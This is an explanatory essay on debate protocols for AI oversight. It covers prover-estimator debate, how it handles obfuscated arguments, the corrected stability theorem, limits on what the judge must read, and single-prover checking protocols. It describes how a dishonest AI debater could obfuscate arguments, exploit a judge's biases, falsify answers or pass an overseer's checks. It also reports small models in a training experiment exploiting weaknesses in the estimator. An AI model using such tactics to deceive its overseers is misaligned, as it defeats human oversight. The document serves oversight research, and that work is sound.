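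## How does prover-estimator debate handle obfuscated arguments?

Someone who knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake can still give each step some probability of being the flawed one. In earlier recursive debates this didn't help, because Bob had to pick one step to attack and lost if he picked a sound one. In prover-estimator debate, Bob (the estimator) only gives probabilities. Alice (the prover) has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, and she can't do that reliably if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

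Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025. Their main theorem relied on a faulty definition of when an argument is stable enough for an honest Alice to win. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, and their correction changed both the definition and the stakes of the game. They are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

### The rules

The protocol covers questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that people could check step by step if they had the time, so Alice can defend whichever answer is correct. Her argument is a tree in which each claim splits into *q* subclaims. After *d* levels of splitting, there are *q*<sup>*d*</sup> claims small enough for a person to judge. A fixed rule determines whether a claim is true from the truth of its subclaims. The rule might require all of the subclaims to hold for a chain of reasoning, or most of them for a review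 of research. A number ρ, which is at least 1, measures how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the claim.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a starting reward of 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> if it matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
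4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
5. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the fixed rule gives the result for the claim. Alice wins or loses the difference between this result and the probability Bob gave the claim earlier, depending on whether she named the right direction. If she said "about right", nothing changes hands.
6. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 3.
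7. After *d* splits, a person judges the claim that is left. Alice wins or loses the difference between the person's verdict and Bob's probability, again depending on the direction she named.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 30 per cent and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims make the claim true in 80 per cent of draws, Alice gains 0.5 times the stake on average. She would have lost the same amount by saying "too high". So Bob can't call a claim unlikely and then accept all the evidence for it without being penalised.

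The stake is 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> in the first round and grows by a factor of ρ each round, reaching 1 when the person judges. Bob's payoff is the opposite of Alice's. In the last round, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the piece of proof that the person checks. As in cross-examination, this stops Alice from changing the proof to suit the point under dispute.

### One hidden flaw

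In the earlier factoring example, Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because none of ten intervals contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he gives her claim a probability of zero, and she gets no starting reward. He doesn't know which interval contains the factor, so he gives each of the ten subclaims a 10 per cent chance of being false.

For simplicity, suppose a person could judge Alice's chosen subclaim immediately. She picks an interval and says that Bob's figure of 90 per cent is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is zero. If she says "too high" instead, she gains 0.9 one time in ten and loses 0.1 the other nine times, which also averages zero.

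If the debate continues, Bob spreads his 10 per cent doubt over the next ten subclaims, at 1 per cent each, and after six splits his doubt about any one claim is one in a million. Under the 2020 rules, he would have lost all but one in a million of these debates. In the general case described by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, there are *q* subclaims and one flaw that neither debater can locate. Bob gives each subclaim a 1/*q* chance of being false. Alice will almost certainly pick a true one, so Bob's probability is off by only 1/*q*, then by 1/*q*<sup>2</sup> after the next split. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she can gain very little.

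Bob has to make his probabilities consistent. If he treated the ten chances as independent, all ten subclaims would come out true in about 35 per cent of draws. That contradicts the zero he gave the whole claim, and Alice could gain by arguing that zero was too low. Bob can avoid this by making each subclaim's probability depend on how the earlier ones came out. He gives the first subclaim a one in ten chance of being false. If it comes out true, he gives the second a one in nine chance, and so on, until the tenth is certain to be false if the other nine came out true. Exactly one subclaim is then false in every draw, and each is equally likely to be false.

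### How sensitive an argument may be

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument, by spreading a little doubt over every subclaim until the conclusion looks false. Whether this works depends on how the argument fits together, which is what ρ measures. Let *z* be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let *z*′ be a random set of answers with errors in it. If *M* is the rule that combines the answers, the argument is *ρ-stable* when, for every such *z*′,

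P[*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)] ≤ ρ · max<sub>*i*</sub> P[*z*′<sub>*i*</sub> ≠ *z*<sub>*i*</sub>]

In words, if each answer on its own is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug judged by the majority of studies. Suppose 75 of 100 studies find that the drug works. At least 25 answers have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each is wrong with probability ε, the average number of wrong answers is 100ε, and the chance of getting 25 or more is at most 100ε/25, or 4ε. So the argument is stable with ρ = 4. If Bob doubts every study by 2 per cent, he can justify at most 8 per cent doubt about the drug. With 10,000 studies and the same three-to-one majority, ρ would still be 4.

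If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, Bob can give each step a 1 per cent chance of failing and arrange for exactly one to fail in every draw, so the conclusion is always false. A chain of *q* steps therefore has ρ = *q*.

The same subclaims can be stable for one answer and unstable for the other. If a program crashes on at least one of 100 inputs, Alice can name one that crashes it. The conclusion then fails only if Bob is wrong about that input, so ρ = 1. If the program crashes on none of them, all 100 inputs have to pass, so ρ = 100. Complexity theorists use a closely related measure, *block sensitivity*, which is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of answers such that changing any one group reverses the result. In the chain, each of the 100 steps is such a group. In the drug example, the 75 favourable studies make three groups of 25, so ρ is at least 3.

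### What the correction changed

The 2025 definition also limited how far small errors could move the conclusion, but it measured those errors by *conditional* probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is wrong given the outcomes of the earlier subclaims. The 2026 definition uses *marginal* probabilities, the overall chance that each subclaim is wrong.

When errors occur together, they can reverse the majority even if each study is unlikely to be wrong. Suppose all 100 studies find that the drug works. Bob gives the first a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. He says the others are certain to be wrong if the first comes out wrong, and certain to be right if it comes out right. Each study then has a 1 per cent marginal chance of being wrong, and the majority reverses in 1 per cent of draws.

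The 2025 definition assumed that Bob's error on every study stayed below some small ε whatever had happened earlier. Under this assumption, with errors of at most 1 per cent, 50 of 100 studies would almost never be wrong in the same draw. The definition therefore made the argument look far more stable than it is against a Bob who links his errors. In the proof, Alice picked the subclaim on which Bob was most wrong in the actual draw, but the proof required his errors to be small in every possible draw. In 99 draws out of 100, she would see one probability off by 1 per cent and 99 exactly right, and nothing would show her the draws in which everything is wrong.

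The corrected definition allows Bob to link his errors in any way he likes. He can always make the relevant errors happen together, so ρ can't be below 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims. In 2025 the theorem required ρ = 1/2, so that errors shrank on the way up the tree. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which announced the protocol, described a stable argument as one where someone who believes each subclaim with 90 per cent probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95 per cent. No argument guarantees this if the errors can be linked, because 90 per cent for each subclaim then supports at most 90 per cent for the conclusion.

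The correction also lowered the stakes the proof requires. In 2025 they had to grow by a factor of 8/ε each round, which is more than 16 because ε had to be below one half. Now they grow by a factor of ρ, which is 4 in the drug example.

### Theorem 6.1

The main theorem concerns questions drawn from a fixed distribution. Each question is *n* bits long, and η is a margin of error that the theorist can choose.

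- *Completeness.* Suppose the honest argument is ρ-stable and Alice can answer every subclaim in it. Then an honest Alice has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- *Soundness.* For every strategy of Alice's, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most P[Alice's answer is right]/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η. He is a circuit of size *O*(*q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup> · *n* · *d*²/η²), and each of its gates may call Alice.

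If the two conditions for completeness each fail on a small share γ of questions, the completeness guarantee still covers at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions. Soundness needs neither condition. Even if a dishonest Alice uses an unstable argument with subclaims that nobody can settle, Bob can still limit her payoff. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety.

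#### Why an honest Alice gets paid

Suppose ρ = 4 and *d* = 2, and Bob insists that a true answer is false. Stability means that if Bob's probability for a claim is wrong by some amount, his probabilities for the subclaims can be consistent with it only if one of them is wrong by at least a quarter of that amount. Alice knows the right answers, so she picks the subclaim with the largest error. Bob can give up the lie at any point.

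| When Bob returns to the truth | His error by then | Stake | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the start, by agreeing with Alice | none | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| in the first round | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| in the second round | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| never, so the person corrects him | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |

Bob's error can shrink by a factor of four in each round, but the stake grows by the same factor, so he gains nothing by waiting. The rewards have to grow by exactly ρ because, if they grew more slowly, Bob could reduce his penalty for lying by spreading the lie over enough rounds. With this growth, his smallest possible penalty is 1/64, or 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, which he gets by agreeing with Alice. The same reasoning works for any ρ and *d*, and for partial lies.

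Alice has to be able to answer the subclaims because otherwise she wouldn't know which of Bob's probabilities was furthest off. In a comment on the announcement, Irving explained that without this condition, stability would be easy to achieve but useless. One could rewrite almost any problem in the algebraic form that single-prover proofs use. This would produce plenty of independent evidence, but Alice wouldn't be able to compute it.

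#### Why a dishonest Alice doesn't

Alice's rewards are bets against Bob's probabilities. A gambler who bets against a weather forecaster can profit only by knowing something the forecast leaves out. If it rains on 30 per cent of the days when the forecaster says 30 per cent, and the gambler can't tell the rainy days from the others, no betting system will make money. Bob may be unable to work out whether each subclaim is true, but his probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell, on average, whether a set of answers came from them or from the truth. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced nearly the same idea in 2021, called *outcome indistinguishability*.

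The proof builds such a Bob for a fixed Alice.

1. Start with a Bob who gives every combination of answers to the *q* subclaims the same probability.
2. Look for a test that tells his answers from the true ones by more than a small margin δ. The test must be a small circuit that makes a few calls to Alice.
3. If there is one, shift Bob's probabilities in the direction that makes the test less successful, and go back to step 2.
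4. If there is none, stop.

This procedure is *online gradient descent*, a standard method that improves a prediction in small steps while an opponent chooses what to penalise at each step. A known theorem limits how much more total error the method can build up than the best fixed prediction. The true answers are a fixed prediction with no error, so the theorem limits Bob's total error. Each test that distinguishes his answers from the true ones adds at least δ to that total, so no such test is left after a limited number of corrections. This number doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are.

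Alice's reward in each round is a quantity that one of these tests could compute, so if no test succeeds, her reward is at most about 2δ per round. Her only other reward is the starting reward, where Bob agrees with her about as often as she is right. If δ is roughly η/(2*d* + 1), her total reward matches the bound in the theorem.

Nobody can carry out the procedure, because step 2 compares Bob's answers with the truth, which may take exponential time to find. But the proof only needs the result to exist. Each correction becomes part of Bob's circuit, so the circuit doesn't have to work it out again. The theorem therefore shows that a fairly small circuit can play Bob's part well, but training still has to find one.

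### Why Alice has to move first

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then ask what happens when both players are strategic. Their Theorem 6.2 concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader, here Alice, commits to the strategy that does best given that the other player will reply with its best response.

Suppose the completeness conditions hold on nearly all questions, η is ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, and neither player could gain more than about η/2 by changing strategy. Then Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions correctly in every such equilibrium. If ε is 1 per cent, that is more than 96 per cent.

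If Alice is honest, she can count on a payoff of 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. If she is wrong on a share *w* of the questions, Bob's strategy from Theorem 6.1 limits her payoff to (1 − *w*)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η. Lying on a share of the questions larger than a few multiples of ε therefore lowers her payoff by more than she could be losing in equilibrium.

The order matters because the proof builds Bob by testing him against a particular Alice. A new Alice might find errors that the old one couldn't, and the proof would then have to build a new Bob for her. An honest Alice can safely commit to her strategy because it works against every Bob. The theorem doesn't show that two models reach this equilibrium if they learn at the same time and at the same speed. To match the theorem, training would have to let Bob adapt thoroughly to each version of Alice.

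Alice's average payoff can also be used to check training. Against a good enough Bob, it can't be much above 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> times the fraction of her answers that are right, so an average near 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> means that she is usually right. If Bob has learned badly, her payoff can be high even when her answers are poor.

### What Bob's strategy costs

The abstract claims that an honest debater can win with "computational efficiency comparable to their opponent". In one respect this is right. The number of times Bob calls Alice doesn't depend on how large her model is, and if *q*, *d* and η are fixed it grows only in proportion to the length of the question. But η isn't free. An honest Alice earns 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, so the margin has to be smaller than that to make any difference between honesty and lying. With η = ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, Bob's size becomes

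*O*(*q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup> · *n* · *d*² · ρ<sup>2(*d*+1)</sup>/ε²)

The full argument has *q*<sup>*d*</sup> steps at the bottom. Each extra level multiplies Bob's work by about ρ² and the size of the full argument by *q*. Bob can do less work than someone who checks every step only if ρ² is less than *q* and the tree is deep enough to make up for the other factors. The following figures are for trees with *q* = 100 and *d* = 3, which have a million steps at the bottom.

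| Every claim in the argument | ρ | Honest Alice's payoff | ρ<sup>2(*d*+1)</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs one decisive piece of evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| follows a three-to-one majority | 4 | 1 in 256 | 65,536 |
| needs all 100 subclaims | 100 | 1 in 100 million | 10<sup>16</sup> |

The protocol doesn't help with chains, or with any other argument in which one bad step is fatal, such as a mathematical proof or the halving of a long computation. For these arguments, the last factor alone is ten billion times the number of steps in the whole argument. For a program of 1,048,576 steps, halving gives *q* = 2, ρ = 2 and *d* = 20, and the last factor is more than four trillion, so running the program would take far less computation.

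Majorities do better, but the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> is a serious obstacle even for them. It comes from keeping a separate probability for each of the 2<sup>*q*</sup> combinations of answers. For a small tree with *q* = 10, *d* = 3 and ρ = 4, a 1,000-bit question and ε at 10 per cent, Bob's bound is about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> if the constant hidden in the *O* is one, while the full argument has only 1,000 steps. With a larger *q*, the bound grows more slowly per level relative to the full argument, but it also starts higher. With ρ = 4 and the same question, the bound is smaller than the full argument only for arguments with more than 10<sup>190</sup> steps.

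In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues claimed a polynomial saving over checking the full argument. The formula for the corrected protocol gives one in the limit, when ρ² is below *q* and the tree keeps getting deeper, but the result is not encouraging for any argument a person would want to settle. However, the formula is only a worst-case upper bound on Bob's computation. In the debate about RSA-2048, Bob plays perfectly by dividing his doubt equally, which takes almost no computation. How much he needs on ordinary questions is still open, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ask whether anyone can prove a lower bound on his size.

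### True arguments that lose

The completeness guarantee does not cover a true argument that is less stable than the rules assume. Suppose the stakes grow by a factor of four each round, as they should for majorities, but Alice's honest argument is a chain with three levels and 100 subclaims per claim. If Bob agrees with her, he loses 1/256, or about 0.004. If he denies her answer, he can spread the error across the subclaims so that his probability for any single step at the bottom is off by only one in a million. When the person confirms that step, Bob loses one millionth. He therefore does better by denying a true answer, and an honest Alice earns almost as little as a dishonest one with an obfuscated argument.

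In the comments on the announcement, Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. She also thought the paper's title was a bit misleading. In her view, the difficulty had always been completeness. A judge can easily avoid rewarding obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one. The hard part is doing this without also ignoring honest arguments that look the same. She said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post.

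Her objection is strong for the primality example. Every step in the proof behind the primality test has to be right, but a mathematician who doubted one of its lemmas could quickly work out whether it was true. Neither debater can do this for Alice's intervals. The judge would like to trust the primality proof and not the argument about intervals, but the rules depend only on how the subclaims combine, and both arguments need all their subclaims to hold. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could detect whether the debaters *would* know which part contained a flaw if there was one.

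More optimistically, she also thought obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice. The general method for constructing them might fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together. Or most things that debaters know might have a short and stable argument, and the people in her experiments might have won more often if they had used more independent lines of evidence. She thought exceptions were easy to find but might be uncommon.

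When another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked for a claim with no stable argument, Barnes replied that stability trades off against length. Adding evidence can often make an argument more stable, but it also makes the tree larger. The important question is how quickly the debate reveals who is lying. Irving agreed that an argument has to be stable, compact and within Alice's knowledge all at once. It isn't clear how many important questions have such arguments. A code reviewer, for example, can't easily show that a program contains no bugs, but a programmer can supply many tests that together can make it likely that the program works, even if no single test proves much. If a program packs all its logic into one enormous function, Bob has good reason to suspect a bug somewhere, and the programmer has no such evidence to offer.

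### Making an argument stable by voting

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed to achieve stability by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence, and repeating this up the tree. John von Neumann used a similar method in the 1950s to show how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

The recipe replaces a risk to usefulness with a risk to safety. If the pieces of evidence aren't independent, the vote can be wrong, and a well-run debate will then reward Alice for defending the wrong result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't check for independence, and they leave open how a judge could establish it.

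An unreviewed forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, shows how serious this can be. Suppose 50 studies all rely on the same faulty measuring device, which fails 1 per cent of the time. Checking the studies one by one shows nothing unusual, because each has the same error rate it would have if it were independent. But when one is wrong they all are, so adding more such studies doesn't reduce the risk. Even weak correlation matters. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.01, any number of pieces of evidence counts for no more than 100 independent ones, measured by the variance of their average. The calculation is elementary and correct, though the post is about the 2025 recipe.

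The 2026 definition of stability doesn't remove this danger. It protects an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob by letting Bob link his errors as he likes. But with the faulty device, the evidence itself is misleading, and the person who judges the last step would confirm it.

### What Bob has to know

The 1/*q* example works because neither debater knows where the flaw is. A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows and Bob doesn't. In the example with ten intervals, she would pick the false subclaim, say that Bob's 90 per cent was too high, and win 0.9 every time. In the theorem this can't happen, because Bob's circuit can call Alice and so use whatever she knows. Irving replied that the two debaters are meant to be the same model or very similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see either Alice's reasoning or the text she is working from. He added that if Alice is a stronger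 or very different model, she may be able to make arguments Bob can't defend against.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about biased judges, such as people who rate any claim with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so she can arrange for the judges' verdicts to contradict one another. If Bob predicts those verdicts, his probabilities are inconsistent and Alice wins the consistency check. If he stays consistent, he disagrees with the judge and she wins the last round. Irving accepted that systematic bias could defeat the method, but said it might be possible to make protocols robust to some kinds of bias.

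The guarantee also holds only on average. If a dishonest Alice picks one of the ten intervals at random and calls Bob's estimate too low, she wins a small amount nine times in ten and loses heavily the tenth time. Her winning a single debate is therefore weak evidence that she was right. The payoffs are useful as a training signal only over many debates, and the signal gets weaker as the tree gets deeper because the honest payoff falls by a factor of ρ with every level.

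Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with this game. Alice and Bob were two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, and they debated questions about long passages of text. Larger models replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, to imitate a game in which Alice leads. They report that the debaters didn't become more truthful, but either exploited weaknesses in Bob's estimates or settled into uninformative play.

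This is weak evidence against the protocol itself, because the models were very small and Bob sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained him to make accurate predictions rather than to minimise Alice's reward, so their game wasn't the zero-sum game in the theorem. But the proof shows only that a good Bob exists, not that training will find him, and the result is consistent with that gap.

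## How much must the judge read, and are two debaters necessary?

A debate saves people time only if the judge can decide it without reading most of it. In the 2018 model the judge reads everything, and in the 2023 protocol with a full transcript Bob sends the judge to a single step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that for every problem in PSPACE, the judge can read as few bits as a number proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Their protocols need two debaters, but five months later Chen and colleagues showed that one prover is sometimes enough, even when the computation depends on human judgement.

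### Counting bits

A problem is represented by a function *f* that maps a question of *n* bits to 0 or 1. Alice argues for 0 and Bob for 1. Both have unlimited computing power, and they take turns writing bits. The judge then reads ℓ bits of the question and the debate, one at a time, and can choose each bit based on those already read. The protocol works if the debater with the right answer can always win. The *debate query complexity* of *f*, written DQC(*f*), is the smallest ℓ for which some protocol works. Bits read from the question count the same as bits read from the debate, and the debate can be any length.

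Suppose the question is whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so for every bit there must be some debate in which the judge reads it. Otherwise the same arguments would win before and after that bit changed, and one of the two verdicts would be wrong. A judge who reads ℓ bits has one possible first location, at most two possible second locations, at most four possible third locations and so on, for a total of at most 2<sup>ℓ</sup> − 1. Covering a million locations therefore takes at least 20 bits. In general, DQC(*f*) is greater than log *n* (to base 2) for any function that depends on all *n* bits.

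A judge who flips coins can't do much better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take pairs of questions that differ in one bit and have opposite answers. For each pair they construct a debate that could occur on either question, so the judge can tell the two apart only by reading the differing bit. With fewer than log *n* − 3 reads, any fixed reading rule covers less than an eighth of the bits, so it gets at least 7/16 of the questions wrong. The judge in the 1995 protocol of Condon and colleagues reads a fixed number of bits, but only because that model doesn't count the bits the judge reads from the question.

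### Checking one gate

The upper bounds come from circuits. A circuit computes a function using gates that each combine two bits into one. Suppose nine people vote 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. Eight gates can answer this if each outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. There are five 1s, so the correct output is 1, but Alice claims it is 0. She has to write down a value for every gate.

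| Gate | Inputs | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | votes 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | gate 1 and vote 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | gate 2 and vote 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | gate 3 and vote 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | gate 4 and vote 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | gate 5 and vote 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | gate 6 and vote 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | gate 7 and vote 9 | 1 | 0 |

Alice's last value has to be 0, which she can only get by breaking the rule at some gate. She breaks it at gate 5, and Bob names that gate, which takes three bits because there are eight gates. The judge reads those three bits, Alice's value for gate 5 (0), her value for gate 4 (1) and vote 6 (0). The two inputs differ, so the gate should have given 1, and Bob wins. If Alice had written 1 for gate 8, Bob would have pointed there and the judge would have seen that she had conceded. If her answer had been right, she could have filled in every gate correctly, and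 Bob would have had no error to name.

The judge read six bits. In general, DQC(*f*) ≤ log(size) + 3, where size is the number of gates. This saves little with nine votes, but with 1,048,576 votes the judge reads 23 bits, compared with a lower bound of 21.

In a second protocol, adapted from a game by Karchmer and Wigderson, the judge reads at most one bit more than the circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Suppose the circuit is "(*a* or *b*) and (*c* or *d*)", where *a* is 1 and the other inputs are 0. Alice says the output is 0, so she must point to a bracket that is 0, and she picks the second. Bob says that bracket is 1, so he must point to *c* or *d* as an input that is 1. The judge reads both moves and the bit Bob chose, finds that it is 0, and declares Alice the winner.

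The length of this debate is only the circuit's depth, whereas in the first protocol Alice writes out every gate. But the judge reads more in this one. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge reads 1,001 bits, compared with 23 in the first protocol.

### Compressing any debate

The first protocol can also be applied to the judge's own computation. In a 2018-style debate, the judge runs a polynomial-time procedure on everything the debaters have written. Once the debate ends, Alice writes out every gate of that computation, Bob points to one, and the judge checks only that gate. If the judge's circuit has a trillion gates, the judge reads about 43 bits. Applying the protocol again to this new judge adds three bits instead of saving any.

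The converse also holds. A judge who reads *a* · log *n* bits can only ever look at about *n*<sup>*a*</sup> locations, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge might do. The debaters can skip any round that the judge never reads. An honest debater imagines some move by the opponent in the missing round and continues from there. This leaves a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge who has the table. So the problems with DQC of order log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length table that may differ for each length of question.

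For a question of a million bits, the judge needs at least 20 queries, and the number that Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee grows with the logarithm of the size of the judge's circuit. Problems outside PSPACE/poly need more than any fixed multiple of log *n* queries. Their conclusion that around 20 queries are enough, however complex the problem is, is therefore too strong. Still, the guaranteed number for a trillion-gate computation is only 43 bits.

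The gap between the two bounds is also hard to close, because raising the lower bound by six bits would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. If someone proved that the judge must read at least log *n* + 6 bits for some problem in NP (26 instead of 20 when the question is a million bits long), the upper bound would imply that the problem's circuits need at least 8*n* gates. The best proven lower bound on gates for an explicit problem is about 5*n*, from 2002, although most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NP need far more.

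The number of bits the judge reads is a weaker guide to a person's time than the paper's title suggests. Everyone must know the judge's circuit, because otherwise Alice can't write out its gates. If a gate stands for a human judgement, checking it means reading the whole query. A clause of 500 characters is about 4,000 bits, roughly a hundred times more than the rest of the judge's reading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how human judgements change the count, what happens when the judge is an opaque language model, whether debaters with limited computing power can keep the count low, and whether debates between real models behave this way.

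### Why a black box seems to require a rival

In the protocol with gates, Bob's only job is to find the error. IP = PSPACE means that a judge doesn't need him when the computation is exactly specified. For problems in NP, the *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") goes further, showing how to rewrite any proof so that a checker who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a fixed chance of noticing that the claim is false. This works because the rewriting spreads every mistake over the whole proof.

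Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the PCP theorem, like IP = PSPACE, is false when the computation can consult a black box. The proofs of both results use algebra to extend each step of the computation to numbers other than 0 and 1. No clause of a contract corresponds to those numbers, so a judge can't ask a person about them.

Without that algebra, a lie can be confined to a small part of the proof. If one clause in a million is bad, a judge who shows a person 1,000 random clauses has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it, but a rival prover can point to it.

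In complexity theory, a theorem *relativises* if it stays true when every party can consult the same black box. Richard Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that IP = PSPACE fails for almost every black box that answers at random. The debate theorem relativises because its final check can be a query to the black box. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers this property essential for any interactive proof result meant to be relevant to AI safety.

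This is a good argument against a single-prover protocol that works for every black box. It is weaker evidence about human judgement, which, unlike a random black box, has patterns a protocol could use. A task can also be designed so that no single judgement decides it.

### One prover and a random sample

Chen and colleagues use both of these openings. Their prover runs in polynomial time, and their judge runs much faster and makes few oracle queries. They cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can cover every computation with an oracle. The counterexample is a computation that makes many queries to a random oracle and whose result depends on every answer. Chen and colleagues avoid this case by restricting either the computation or the oracle.

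Their first condition is *robustness*. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when someone changes at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. If a changed answer leads the computation to ask different questions later, those questions get their correct answers and don't count as further changes. The simplest protocol for such computations has three steps:

1. The prover runs the computation, lists every query with its answer, and sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list. The fingerprint comes from a *hash function*, for which nobody can feasibly find two lists with the same fingerprint.
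2. The prover shows that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and makes the computation output yes. This step takes the answers as given, so it involves no oracle, and a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992 can handle it.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the judge puts those queries to the oracle.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the sample misses all of them with probability at most about 14 per cent. If fewer are false, the output is still right. The oracle therefore only has to answer 2/ε queries, however long the computation is.

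The earlier tree of evidence about a drug, in which every claim follows a three-to-one majority, shows how much this can reduce the judge's work. With three levels and 100 subclaims per claim, a person would need to make a million judgements to check everything at the bottom. To overturn the conclusion, a dishonest prover must falsify at least 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 of them, or one in 64. About 128 random checks are therefore enough, without a rival to find the false ones.

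The table lists the four protocols, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. *D* is the depth of the computation, and *d* is the number of levels of queries when later queries depend on earlier answers.

| Condition | Dishonest prover's computing power | Queries to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| robust, and no query depends on an earlier answer | unlimited | 1/ε | *D* |
| robust | unlimited | *d*/ε | *dD* |
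| robust | polynomial time | 1/ε | constant |
| oracle is a low-degree polynomial | polynomial time | 1 | log *n* |

A prover with unlimited computing power could find a second list with the same fingerprint, so in the first two protocols the judge has to check that each entry the prover reveals belongs to the true list. If queries don't depend on earlier answers, the judge uses an ordinary single-prover proof to confirm that the prover revealed the right query, and checks the answer with the oracle. If queries do depend on earlier answers, the prover first sends a checksum for each level, and the judge works back from the last level to the first.

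The fourth protocol needs no robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that also gives values at points that aren't real questions. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its queries and another that encodes the answers. The judge picks a random point and uses the oracle to check whether the two are consistent there. If they are inconsistent anywhere, they are almost always inconsistent at a random point. The protocol relies on algebraic structure that a black box doesn't provide, so it doesn't work when the oracle is a person. Chen and colleagues suggest databases as an application, because any table of yes-or-no entries extends to such a polynomial. But a value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so somebody the judge trusts must still process the whole database.

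### What a second debater still adds

A single prover doesn't help with the contract. If all 300 clauses must be acceptable, one false answer reverses the result, and the protocol would need more than 600 samples to catch that answer with the same reliability. Having a person read all 300 clauses takes less work.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption, since a result that depends on a few error-prone human answers doesn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority, but this doesn't work in our example. Suppose 101 people judge each clause and 91 of them would reject the one bad clause. The prover only has to falsify 41 of the 30,300 answers to get that clause approved, and catching this takes about 1,500 samples. Voting protects each clause against stray errors, but the answers the prover must falsify are still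 a tiny fraction of the whole list. Voting does help in doubly-efficient debate, because Bob can point to the bad clause.

The UK AI Security Institute funded this work through its Alignment Project. In the project's research agenda, the institute expects most practical computations to have at least one such weak point, a step where a mistake is fatal. One example is restating the question before gathering evidence.

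The consequences of a fragile step also differ. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) that prover-estimator debate gives no answer when an argument isn't stable. A single-prover protocol relies on robustness to make false claims fail. If the judge wrongly believes that a computation is robust, a prover can change one decisive answer and probably won't be caught.

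An honest prover can also lose, because the judge rejects if any sampled answer differs from the oracle's. A prover that mispredicts people's answers 1 per cent of the time has about a 72 per cent chance of failing at least one of 128 checks. A rule that tolerated a few mismatches might fix this, but the theorem doesn't include one. The theorem also treats human judgement as fixed, whereas the 2023 debate protocol has a version for judgements that vary from person to person.

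A single-prover protocol doesn't need a good opponent. In their summary for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes one model is honest and the two are evenly matched. The objection about honesty is a little unfair, since the debate theorems assume only that an honest strategy exists and would win. The need for evenly matched models is a real weakness, because an error that Bob is too weak to find goes unchallenged. A random sample finds errors at the same rate however clever the prover is, as long as the prover can't break the hash function.

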